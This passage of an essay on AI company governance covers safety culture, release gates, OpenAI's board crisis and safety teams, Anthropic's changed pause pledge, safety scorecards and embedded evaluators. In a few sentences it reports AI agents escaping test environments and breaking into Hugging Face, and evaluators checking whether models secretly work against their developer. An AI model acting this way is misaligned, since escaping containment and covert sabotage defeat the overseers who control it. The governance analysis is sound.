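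However, his own remedy is also largely procedural. He wants frontier developers to run like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", so that one human error cannot cause a disaster. Redundancy, such as a second independent reviewer for every launch, needs budgets, spare staff and rules about who must check what, and a company cannot get these just by asking people to be humbler.

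Still, culture limits how much redundancy can achieve. Suppose each of three reviewers misses a dangerous fault one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. But if a shared optimistic assumption hides the fault from all three in one case in twenty, the chance that they all miss it rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1 per cent. Adding a fourth reviewer with the same optimism would hardly change this figure. Robinson's diagnosis and his remedy are therefore more compatible than they first appear, since the layers he asks for protect against individual mistakes and a change of culture would make shared ones less likely.

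A defender of OpenAI's approach could answer that releasing models gradually and fixing what goes wrong gives the company information that planning would not. Aviation became safe partly through crash investigations. Robinson disagrees because the first serious AI failure may be too large to learn from. He thinks an irreversible loss of control would do far more harm than a meltdown at any one reactor. He also acknowledges that existing expertise will not be enough. Nuclear engineers understand how a reactor works, but AI companies still need "new science" to ensure that more capable models behave safely when nobody is watching.

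### Why a company cannot install a safety culture

Kroll and colleagues agree that AI companies should learn from nuclear power and aviation, but warn them not to treat culture as a component. They draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey, who noticed that engineers often talk about culture as if they could install it like an operating system.

In this account, culture determines which actions people regard as legitimate but does not ensure that they are carried out. It may allow a junior pilot to override a captain, but whether the override holds depends on the airline having decided beforehand to accept a delay or a wasted flight. Similarly, an open culture may let the evaluator present her three bad runs, but she also needs leaders who have agreed in advance which results would stop the launch.

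Adding a critic to the process may not help. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people playing devil's advocate had less effect than people who really disagreed. Kroll and colleagues conclude that a critic also needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Otherwise the company can point to the critic as proof of scrutiny and carry on as before. Similarly, they argue that documents describing a model's data and limits can help staff work through a problem or become a formality that nobody reads.

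They are more encouraging about site reliability engineering, a discipline that developed at Google to keep online services running. Its main tool is an error budget. If a team promises that a service will be available 99.9 per cent of the time, the service may be down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once outages use up that time, the team stops launching new features until the service is stable again. Leaders can usually overrule this, but they then have to accept a written review, which is meant to make overruling unpleasant.

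Engineers had to win this arrangement from managers who wanted to ship. It is now both a rule and a norm, and an engineer who delays a launch under it does not have to justify the delay each time. It shows that software companies can bind themselves in advance. But a company loses customers the same day its service fails, so it has its own reasons to keep the rule. Kroll and colleagues argue that where safety conflicts with both a company's short-term and long-term interests, the obligation has to come from outside, for example through regulation.

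They also reject the concern with extinction and hypothetical future systems, and want companies to concentrate on harms that are already happening. Robinson worries about such future systems. A reader can accept their account of organisations without agreeing with them on this, since a rushed company that punishes bad news will handle both kinds of hazard poorly.

David Manheim, an AI policy researcher, argued in a 2023 preprint that safety culture is essential because audits and standards turn into box-ticking when people do not care about the outcome. But he gave several reasons to expect that it will be hard to transfer to AI. Safety cultures usually rest on agreement about the risks, which AI researchers lack. Nuclear operators and airlines know that a serious accident will halt their business, whereas AI companies have had less to fear. AI companies also inherited their norms from universities,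 where few people consider the risks of their research, and from start-ups, where people admire speed.

Manheim argued that routine keeps hazards in mind, as when a pilot runs through a checklist before every flight. Checklists work best for current and familiar dangers, so they do less to build a culture around hazards that are rare or have not yet occurred. For these, he suggested that companies could use methods for finding future problems, such as risk analysis, audits and red-teaming, in which staff attack their own system to find its faults.

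Some of these reasons have weakened since 2023. OpenAI stopped some of its work after the break-in at Hugging Face, and escapes from test environments have become frequent enough for staff to practise responding to them. But agreement about the most serious risks has hardly improved, as the dispute between Dario Amodei and Jensen Huang shows.

### When informal norms are enough

Whether an informal norm holds depends largely on whether colleagues' disapproval outweighs the temptation to break it. Suppose an engineer would gain g by quietly skipping a test. Colleagues notice with probability q, a share s of those who notice disapprove, and the full disapproval of everyone would cost her d. If she considers only these consequences, the norm holds when

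q × s × d > g.

In an invented example, an engineer in a team of eight is deciding whether to skip a test. Her colleagues would notice with probability q = 0.8 and, if they noticed, would disapprove with probability s = 0.9. If their disapproval would be a loss of d = 10 to her, the expected loss from skipping is 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.2. She will run the test if finishing early would gain her 3. In a department of 800, colleagues rarely see one another's logs and disagree about whether the test matters, so q might be 0.2 and s 0.5. The expected loss is then 1, and she skips the test. Competition can break the norm even in the small team, because a rival's launch might raise the gain from finishing early to 8, which exceeds the expected loss of 7.2.

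Conscience also restrains people, which the inequality leaves out. But it does show why informal norms depend on four conditions.

| Condition | How it supports a norm | Eight people making crop-monitoring software | A frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small size | Colleagues see one another's work | Yes | Only within a team |
| Quick feedback | A skipped test soon causes a visible fault | Yes, farmers complain within days | For outages and small incidents, but not for catastrophes |
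| Shared view of risk | Most colleagues disapprove of the same things | Probably | No, staff disagree about the gravest risks |
| Weak competition | Cutting a corner gains little | Depends on the market | No |

Kroll and colleagues describe a project that came close to meeting all four. Wikipedia built a set of models called ORES to help volunteers find damaging edits. Volunteers corrected many of the models' biases and mistakes by reporting errors, testing early versions, adjusting settings and relabelling the training data. They could see when an edit was wrongly flagged, they broadly agreed on what counted as damage, and no competitor was about to launch first. Even so, the organisers had to deliberately design the project so that volunteers' complaints could change the models.

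The norms of Ellickson's ranchers also had limits. When a car hit a cow on the highway, the losses were large and the driver was often a stranger, so people turned to insurers and lawyers. Ellickson also argued that a close-knit group's norms serve its members' welfare, possibly at the expense of outsiders. This matters for AI companies because their most serious risks fall mostly on outsiders.

A frontier developer can therefore leave a good deal to informal norms. These can keep the evaluator's team logging results honestly, sharing odd results early and admitting when a test was badly designed, because everyone involved sees the work and nobody gains much by hiding it. Informal norms are less reliable for handling her request to delay the launch by a week. That request affects people outside the team who disagree about the danger, and the gain from refusing it is large. If the launch does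 lead to a catastrophe years later, disapproval will come too late to matter.

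## Formal structures and whether they hold under pressure

If colleagues' disapproval isn't enough to get the evaluator a week's delay, she needs someone with the authority to stop the launch. AI companies have created safety teams, release officers, pause policies, boards and trusts, and have brought in outside evaluators. Any of these could in principle help her, but how well they hold under pressure depends on who can override or abolish them, and on whether the people who run them hear about her three bad runs in time.

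### Five structures and their powers

| Structure | Who can override it | Who can abolish it | What its members need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team with its own budget | The executives it advises | The chief executive, in a reorganisation | What models do during training, not only just before launch |
| Officer who can block a release | The chief executive or the board | Whoever wrote the officer's powers | Test results, before anyone announces a launch date |
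| Written policy that triggers a pause | Whoever judges whether a model has crossed the threshold | The board that adopted it | Results clear enough to settle that question |
| Board or trust that can remove executives | Formally few people, in practice staff and investors | Shareholders or founders, depending on the company's charter | Bad news that the chief executive has not filtered |
| Outside auditor or embedded evaluator | The company, by redacting or ignoring the findings | The company, by ending the contract, unless a law requires the audit | Logs, models and frank conversations with staff |

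A safety team can investigate and advise, but someone else usually makes the decisions. Its budget protects it only if the team can spend the money without asking for approval. If the team has to request computing time every week, the executive who allocates the chips can give it too little without saying that safety matters less than the launch.

An officer with a veto is a stronger check, though that power may not survive its first use. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared twelve companies' public policies on catastrophic risk and found that only Anthropic's clearly described an executive risk officer. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approved training and release decisions, but shared the "ultimate determination" with the chief executive. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes recommendations.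 OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group, though a board committee can reverse their decision. An officer will probably use a veto more freely if only the board can dismiss them.

A written pause policy lets a company decide what should stop a launch before anyone has set a launch date, when there is less pressure to go ahead. But someone still has to judge whether a model has crossed the policy's threshold, and two companies with the same threshold could require different levels of certainty. If tests leave a 60 per cent probability that the model has crossed it, a company that pauses only when it is 95 per cent sure will go ahead, while one that pauses unless the probability is below 5 per cent will stop.

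A board that can remove executives has the greatest power but few occasions to use it. No sensible director would dismiss a chief executive over three test runs. Directors need a smaller power, such as ordering more tests, to get the evaluator her week, and they need a way to hear about the runs from someone other than the chief executive. An outside evaluator cannot order a delay, but can tell the public that the company launched despite a warning, if the contract allows it.

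### Decoupling and how to detect it

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan introduced the idea of decoupling and explained why it happens. Governments, investors and the public expect a respectable organisation to have certain offices and procedures, and trust one that has them, whether or not these are useful. But following the procedures strictly could interfere with the work. Managers therefore let the work depart from the procedures, avoid inspecting too closely and assume that everyone is acting in good faith.

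Decoupling can happen without anyone being cynical. Members of a safety committee may read every report carefully while product teams set launch dates that leave no time to act on the committee's findings.

The simplest way to detect decoupling is to compare dates. If a company regularly announces launches before its reviewers have finished, the reviewers are not influencing whether products launch. An investigator can also look for tests or launches that bypassed the structure. In late 2022, for example, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed the test. Microsoft first denied this to the New York Times in 2024, then confirmed it.

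A committee that never objects is another warning sign. If one launch in ten deserves a delay, the chance that 20 launches in a row deserve approval is 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent. For 40 in a row, it is 1.5 per cent. But a perfect record can also mean that teams fix faults beforehand because they expect the committee to find them, which is how a release gate ought to work. To tell the difference, an investigator has to see what the teams changed in the weeks before each review.

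### OpenAI's board and the staff revolt of 2023

A non-profit controlled OpenAI's profit-making company, so the non-profit's directors could remove the chief executive and investors could not outvote them. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because, they said, he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave staff almost no further explanation.

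Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept, including Ilya Sutskever, who as a director had voted to dismiss Altman. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The directors could dismiss a chief executive, but they could not make the staff stay, and without its staff OpenAI would have had little left for a non-profit to control. Employees had several reasons to sign. Many were loyal to Altman or angry that nobody had explained the decision. The crisis also threatened an upcoming sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

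OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dispute. According to the company's summary of March 2024, the directors had lost trust in Altman but were not acting on concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The summary also criticised them for acting without a full inquiry. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said two months later that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. On either account, the directors lacked information they needed. If they had employed their own staff, spoken regularly to safety researchers and prepared an explanation, they might have kept more of the company on their side.

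OpenAI has since given directors a smaller power that they could use more often. In September 2024 it made its Safety and Security Committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, independent of management. When it restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a model's release. Executives would find it hard to abolish a power that two state officials are watching. But there is no well-documented case of the committee stopping a launch that management wanted, and staff could still threaten to leave if it did.

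### OpenAI's safety teams

A chief executive can close a safety team without asking the board or anyone outside the company, and OpenAI has closed or reorganised several. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had "secured to date", to be used over four years. The promise did not cover computing power acquired later, so the team's share of the total could shrink even if OpenAI kept its word.

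If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, it owed the team 20, or five a year. If the company used 50 units in the first year and tripled its use every year, the team's share would have been as follows.

| Year | Company's use | Team's use | Team's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 2 | 150 | 5 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 450 | 5 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 1,350 | 5 | 0.4% |

These figures are invented, and the team seems to have received less than it was promised anyway. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never got close to its 20 per cent and that leaders repeatedly turned down its requests. When Jan Leike resigned that month, complaining that his team was short of computing power, Altman replied publicly that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". Leike led the team and could point to a public promise, but he had no way to make the company keep it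 except by leaving.

OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote the company's mission among staff and the public. The team had no power over launches. In February 2026 the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team and moved its roughly seven members to other work. A spokesperson described this as a routine reorganisation. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's chief futurist but had left by August, according to The Next Web. Closing the team didn't weaken any check on launches, but the company lost a group whose job was to remind staff of its mission.

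The Preparedness team mattered more because it assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, telling The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for these areas, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, moved to work on AI that improves itself.

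If Jain can compare the risks across all these groups and tell executives that a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI may have lost little. In early August, the company slowed the release of its Astra model because of its cyber capabilities, which is the kind of decision the Preparedness team existed to inform. OpenAI has not said who made that decision, so outsiders do not know whose advice would matter next time.

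The Next Web also counted the closure of the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams as part of a pattern. Establishing a pattern would require comparing safety teams with OpenAI's other teams. The company also shut down Sora, its video application, and by one count twelve executives left in 2026. If product teams disappear just as often, the closures are better evidence of constant reorganisation than of hostility to safety. But constant reorganisation can itself weaken safety work, as ethics staff interviewed by Ali and colleagues found.

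### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards, grouped into AI Safety Levels, for models that reached certain dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic could not put those safeguards in place, it had to pause development and deployment.

This policy changed the company's work. Anthropic (2026) says that it developed better filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons to meet the third level, ASL-3, and activated those safeguards in May 2025. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. These are the company's own claims, but outsiders can check the filters and the dates.

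On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer includes the pledge to pause. The company gave several reasons:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. By the time a long laboratory trial of biological risks had finished, more powerful models were available.
- Governments had done less than it had hoped, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
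- It might be unable to meet the highest levels alone. It cited a RAND report that calls the strongest security standard "currently not possible".

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new policy keeps Anthropic's existing safeguards but turns some of the stronger ones it had planned into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it calls ambitious but not binding. The old pledge was weaker than many people thought, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent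 protection.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the revision but came to prefer it to a pledge that Anthropic would not have kept. They also thought the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could mean a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, although it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". But Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

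Changing a policy openly is better than keeping it on paper and ignoring it. But the pledge held while the safeguards were affordable, and Anthropic dropped it before reaching the levels that required expensive ones. Staff and competitors can reasonably conclude that it would revise other promises in the same way. If the evaluator worked at Anthropic, she could no longer cite the pledge when requesting a delay, though she could still ask for her result to be included in the next risk report.

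In August 2026, six months after it dropped the pledge, Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, although no written threshold required it to. A company can therefore pause without a pause policy, but such a pause depends on what its leaders think at the time, whereas a policy is meant to bind them when they would rather carry on.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could in theory have resisted the change. Its trustees hold no shares in the company, and they can influence who runs it because they elect most of its directors. Under the earlier policy, as Stelling and colleagues described it, the board approved changes and the company consulted the trustees. Under version 3.0, the board and the trust must both approve a risk report if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to the risk competitors already pose. The trustees therefore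 have a veto, but only over decisions justified in that way.

According to Anthropic's original 2023 description of the trust, a large enough majority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. There is no public evidence that the trustees have ever overruled the founders, or that they objected to losing the pledge. They may have been persuaded, but it is hard to tell from outside whether trustees agree with management or cannot stop it.

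### What outside scores measure

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, most of which they adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, giving firm commitments higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, then two more reviewed all the scores. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for the Canadian developer Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

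A company that copied the industry's best provision on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent overall. In governance, which covers who decides, who advises and who checks, it would have scored 75 per cent, compared with a median of 20. Companies could therefore improve their governance a great deal by copying one another. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

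Three criteria in the study concerned culture directly. For leaders' commitment to managing risk, Anthropic, Amazon, xAI and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, each received 50 per cent, while Meta and Google DeepMind received 10. For making attention to risk part of daily work, Nvidia received 75, but eight of the twelve companies received 10 or less. For encouraging staff to speak up, Anthropic and G42 received 90, Microsoft and xAI 75, and OpenAI 25. (Stelling's organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write its policy, as the paper discloses.)

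These scores measure what companies promise in one document. xAI earned its 50 for leadership partly by writing that it "seriously considers safety and security". OpenAI scored low on speaking up because its safety framework did not include a promise to protect staff from retaliation, although its separate policy on raising concerns does. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may underrate a careful company with a vague document and overrate a careless one with a detailed document. They note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without publishing the safety information it had promised in its framework.

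The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses broader evidence. For the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, news reports and the companies' survey answers. The institute averaged their grades. The table compares the two assessments for the five main frontier developers.

| Company | Framework, overall | Framework, governance | Safety Index, overall | Safety Index, governance |
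|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C− |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | F | F |

The two assessments rank the companies in almost the same order, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because the panel also read the frameworks. The assessments differ most on xAI. It scored higher than Google DeepMind on written governance, but the panel gave it a failing grade and saw no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Anthropic's framework was scored before version 3.0, and the panel advised the company to restore its pledge.

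The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the industry's voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. The institute's panel also wanted OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group. It could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without executives' consent.

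The index is also an imperfect measure of conduct. The institute campaigns for stronger AI regulation, and several members of the panel are prominent critics of the industry. The panel considered evidence up to 3 June 2026, when few people outside OpenAI knew that its agents were escaping their test environment. A few weeks before those agents broke into Hugging Face, the panel gave OpenAI a C+ for assessing risks, the highest mark of the nine companies, though a company that runs more tests than its rivals can still fail to act on a warning.

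To score conduct, an assessor would need figures that companies rarely publish, such as how much computing time the safety team actually used, how often leaders overrode a reviewer and how long staff took to stop a run after an alert. California's SB 53 gives the documents some force by allowing fines of up to $1 million for companies that break their own frameworks. Anthropic earns that much revenue in about 12 minutes at its 2026 rate. The fines also give companies a reason to write vaguely, because vague commitments are harder to break.

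### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could check conduct if companies let them observe it. The "embedded" evaluators whom Amodei and Altman promised to admit in September 2026 would do this from inside the companies.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and it and Accenture already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Other evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have significant commercial ties to the companies they assess. Faculty may do honest work, but Accenture could lose a valuable partner if Faculty writes a harsh report.

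The arrangement with METR is stronger. Six of its researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports. Anthropic cannot block their publications and can ask them to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which carries out narrower biosafety reviews, still needs permission to publish.

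Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. But a regulator employs those inspectors and the bank cannot dismiss them, whereas Anthropic can dismiss METR.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI can redact confidential information but cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, because OpenAI decides what access each assessment needs instead of treating the evaluators like employees.

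Apollo may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This condition would matter to an evaluator with a worrying result. If an employee mentions three bad runs in conversation, Apollo has to find the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm the runs. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal.

The companies did not offer these terms at first. As late as 5 October, both were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies have a legitimate worry that an evaluator could take trade secrets to a rival, but a rival would sometimes want the same details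 that show how dangerous a model is.

Even unlimited access would not make evaluations conclusive. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to know whether results generalise much beyond the settings in which researchers tested the model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also describes an unequal relationship between evaluators and the companies that give them access. Most evaluators are small non-profits, and nobody has settled who should pay them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the problem, "as always, is money".

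### The White House accord and Illinois's audit law

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Business Standard's *US AI accord* describe its four layers. Companies should monitor their models, give an internal team the power to check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the internal team's and the outside reviewer's reports.

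The design is sensible because the auditor can reach directors without going through the chief executive. But the accord is voluntary, and the government does not appoint the auditors or prescribe how they test. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She has an interest because she runs a firm that sells such assessments, but a company that can choose any auditor may well choose a lenient one.

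| Promise | Carried out by late November 2026 | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will admit evaluators with access like that of employees | Six METR researchers have it and can publish | Whether their access outlasts a damaging report |
| OpenAI will do the same | It has signed agreements with four organisations | Access like that of employees |
| Accord signatories will use an outside auditor or evaluator | Anthropic and OpenAI have named theirs | Common standards for all six companies |
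| A board committee will oversee the controls | Anthropic and OpenAI have safety committees | Whether a committee would stop a profitable launch |

Illinois instead requires audits by law. A developer can end its contract with an evaluator after a bad report, but only legislators or a court can remove a legal duty. How much such a law achieves depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, and on what the auditor may see. An auditor who reads only the company's documents will repeat the mistake of scoring companies on their promises. One who compares those documents with launch dates, computing budgets and messages could detect decoupling between policy and practice.

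### What to add as a company grows

In a company of ten, everyone sits in the same room, so people can notice that a colleague is worried without a board committee. The company still needs to decide in advance what would stop a launch, because the founder who wants to launch is probably also the one who reads the test results. As the company grows, it needs people whose jobs do not depend on the launch, and later people whom the chief executive cannot dismiss.

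A release gate delays a launch, on average, by the length of the review plus the chance of finding a serious fault multiplied by the time it takes to fix. A two-day review with a 15 per cent chance of finding a fault that takes ten days to fix would cause an average delay of 2 + 0.15 × 10, or 3.5 days. Only the two days of review are due to the gate, because the company would otherwise have to fix the fault after customers had found it.

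There is little public evidence on what these structures cost. Anthropic says it introduced its ASL-3 safeguards "at reasonable costs", but gives no figures. The table therefore contains rough estimates for a company that launches something every two months.

| Staff | Structure to add | Who can override it | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A page listing the results that would stop a launch, written before testing begins | The founders, who must write down why | Half a day per launch |
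| 10 | A second signature from someone who did not build the product | The founders, after telling an outside adviser | An hour or two per launch |
| 100 | An officer who can block a release and whom only the board can dismiss | The board | Two days per launch, plus any repairs |
| 100 | A safety team of five with its own yearly budget for staff and computing | The chief executive, but only when the next budget is due | No direct delay, but five fewer people building the product |
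| 1,000 | A board committee that can order more tests or halt a release | The full board, in writing | One to three days per major launch |
| 1,000 | A pause policy that the company can weaken only after six months' notice | Nobody during those six months | Nothing until a model crosses a threshold, then weeks or months |
| 1,000 | An embedded evaluator with the right to publish and a contract of several years | Nobody, except for agreed redactions | Several weeks to set up, then a few hours of staff time a week |
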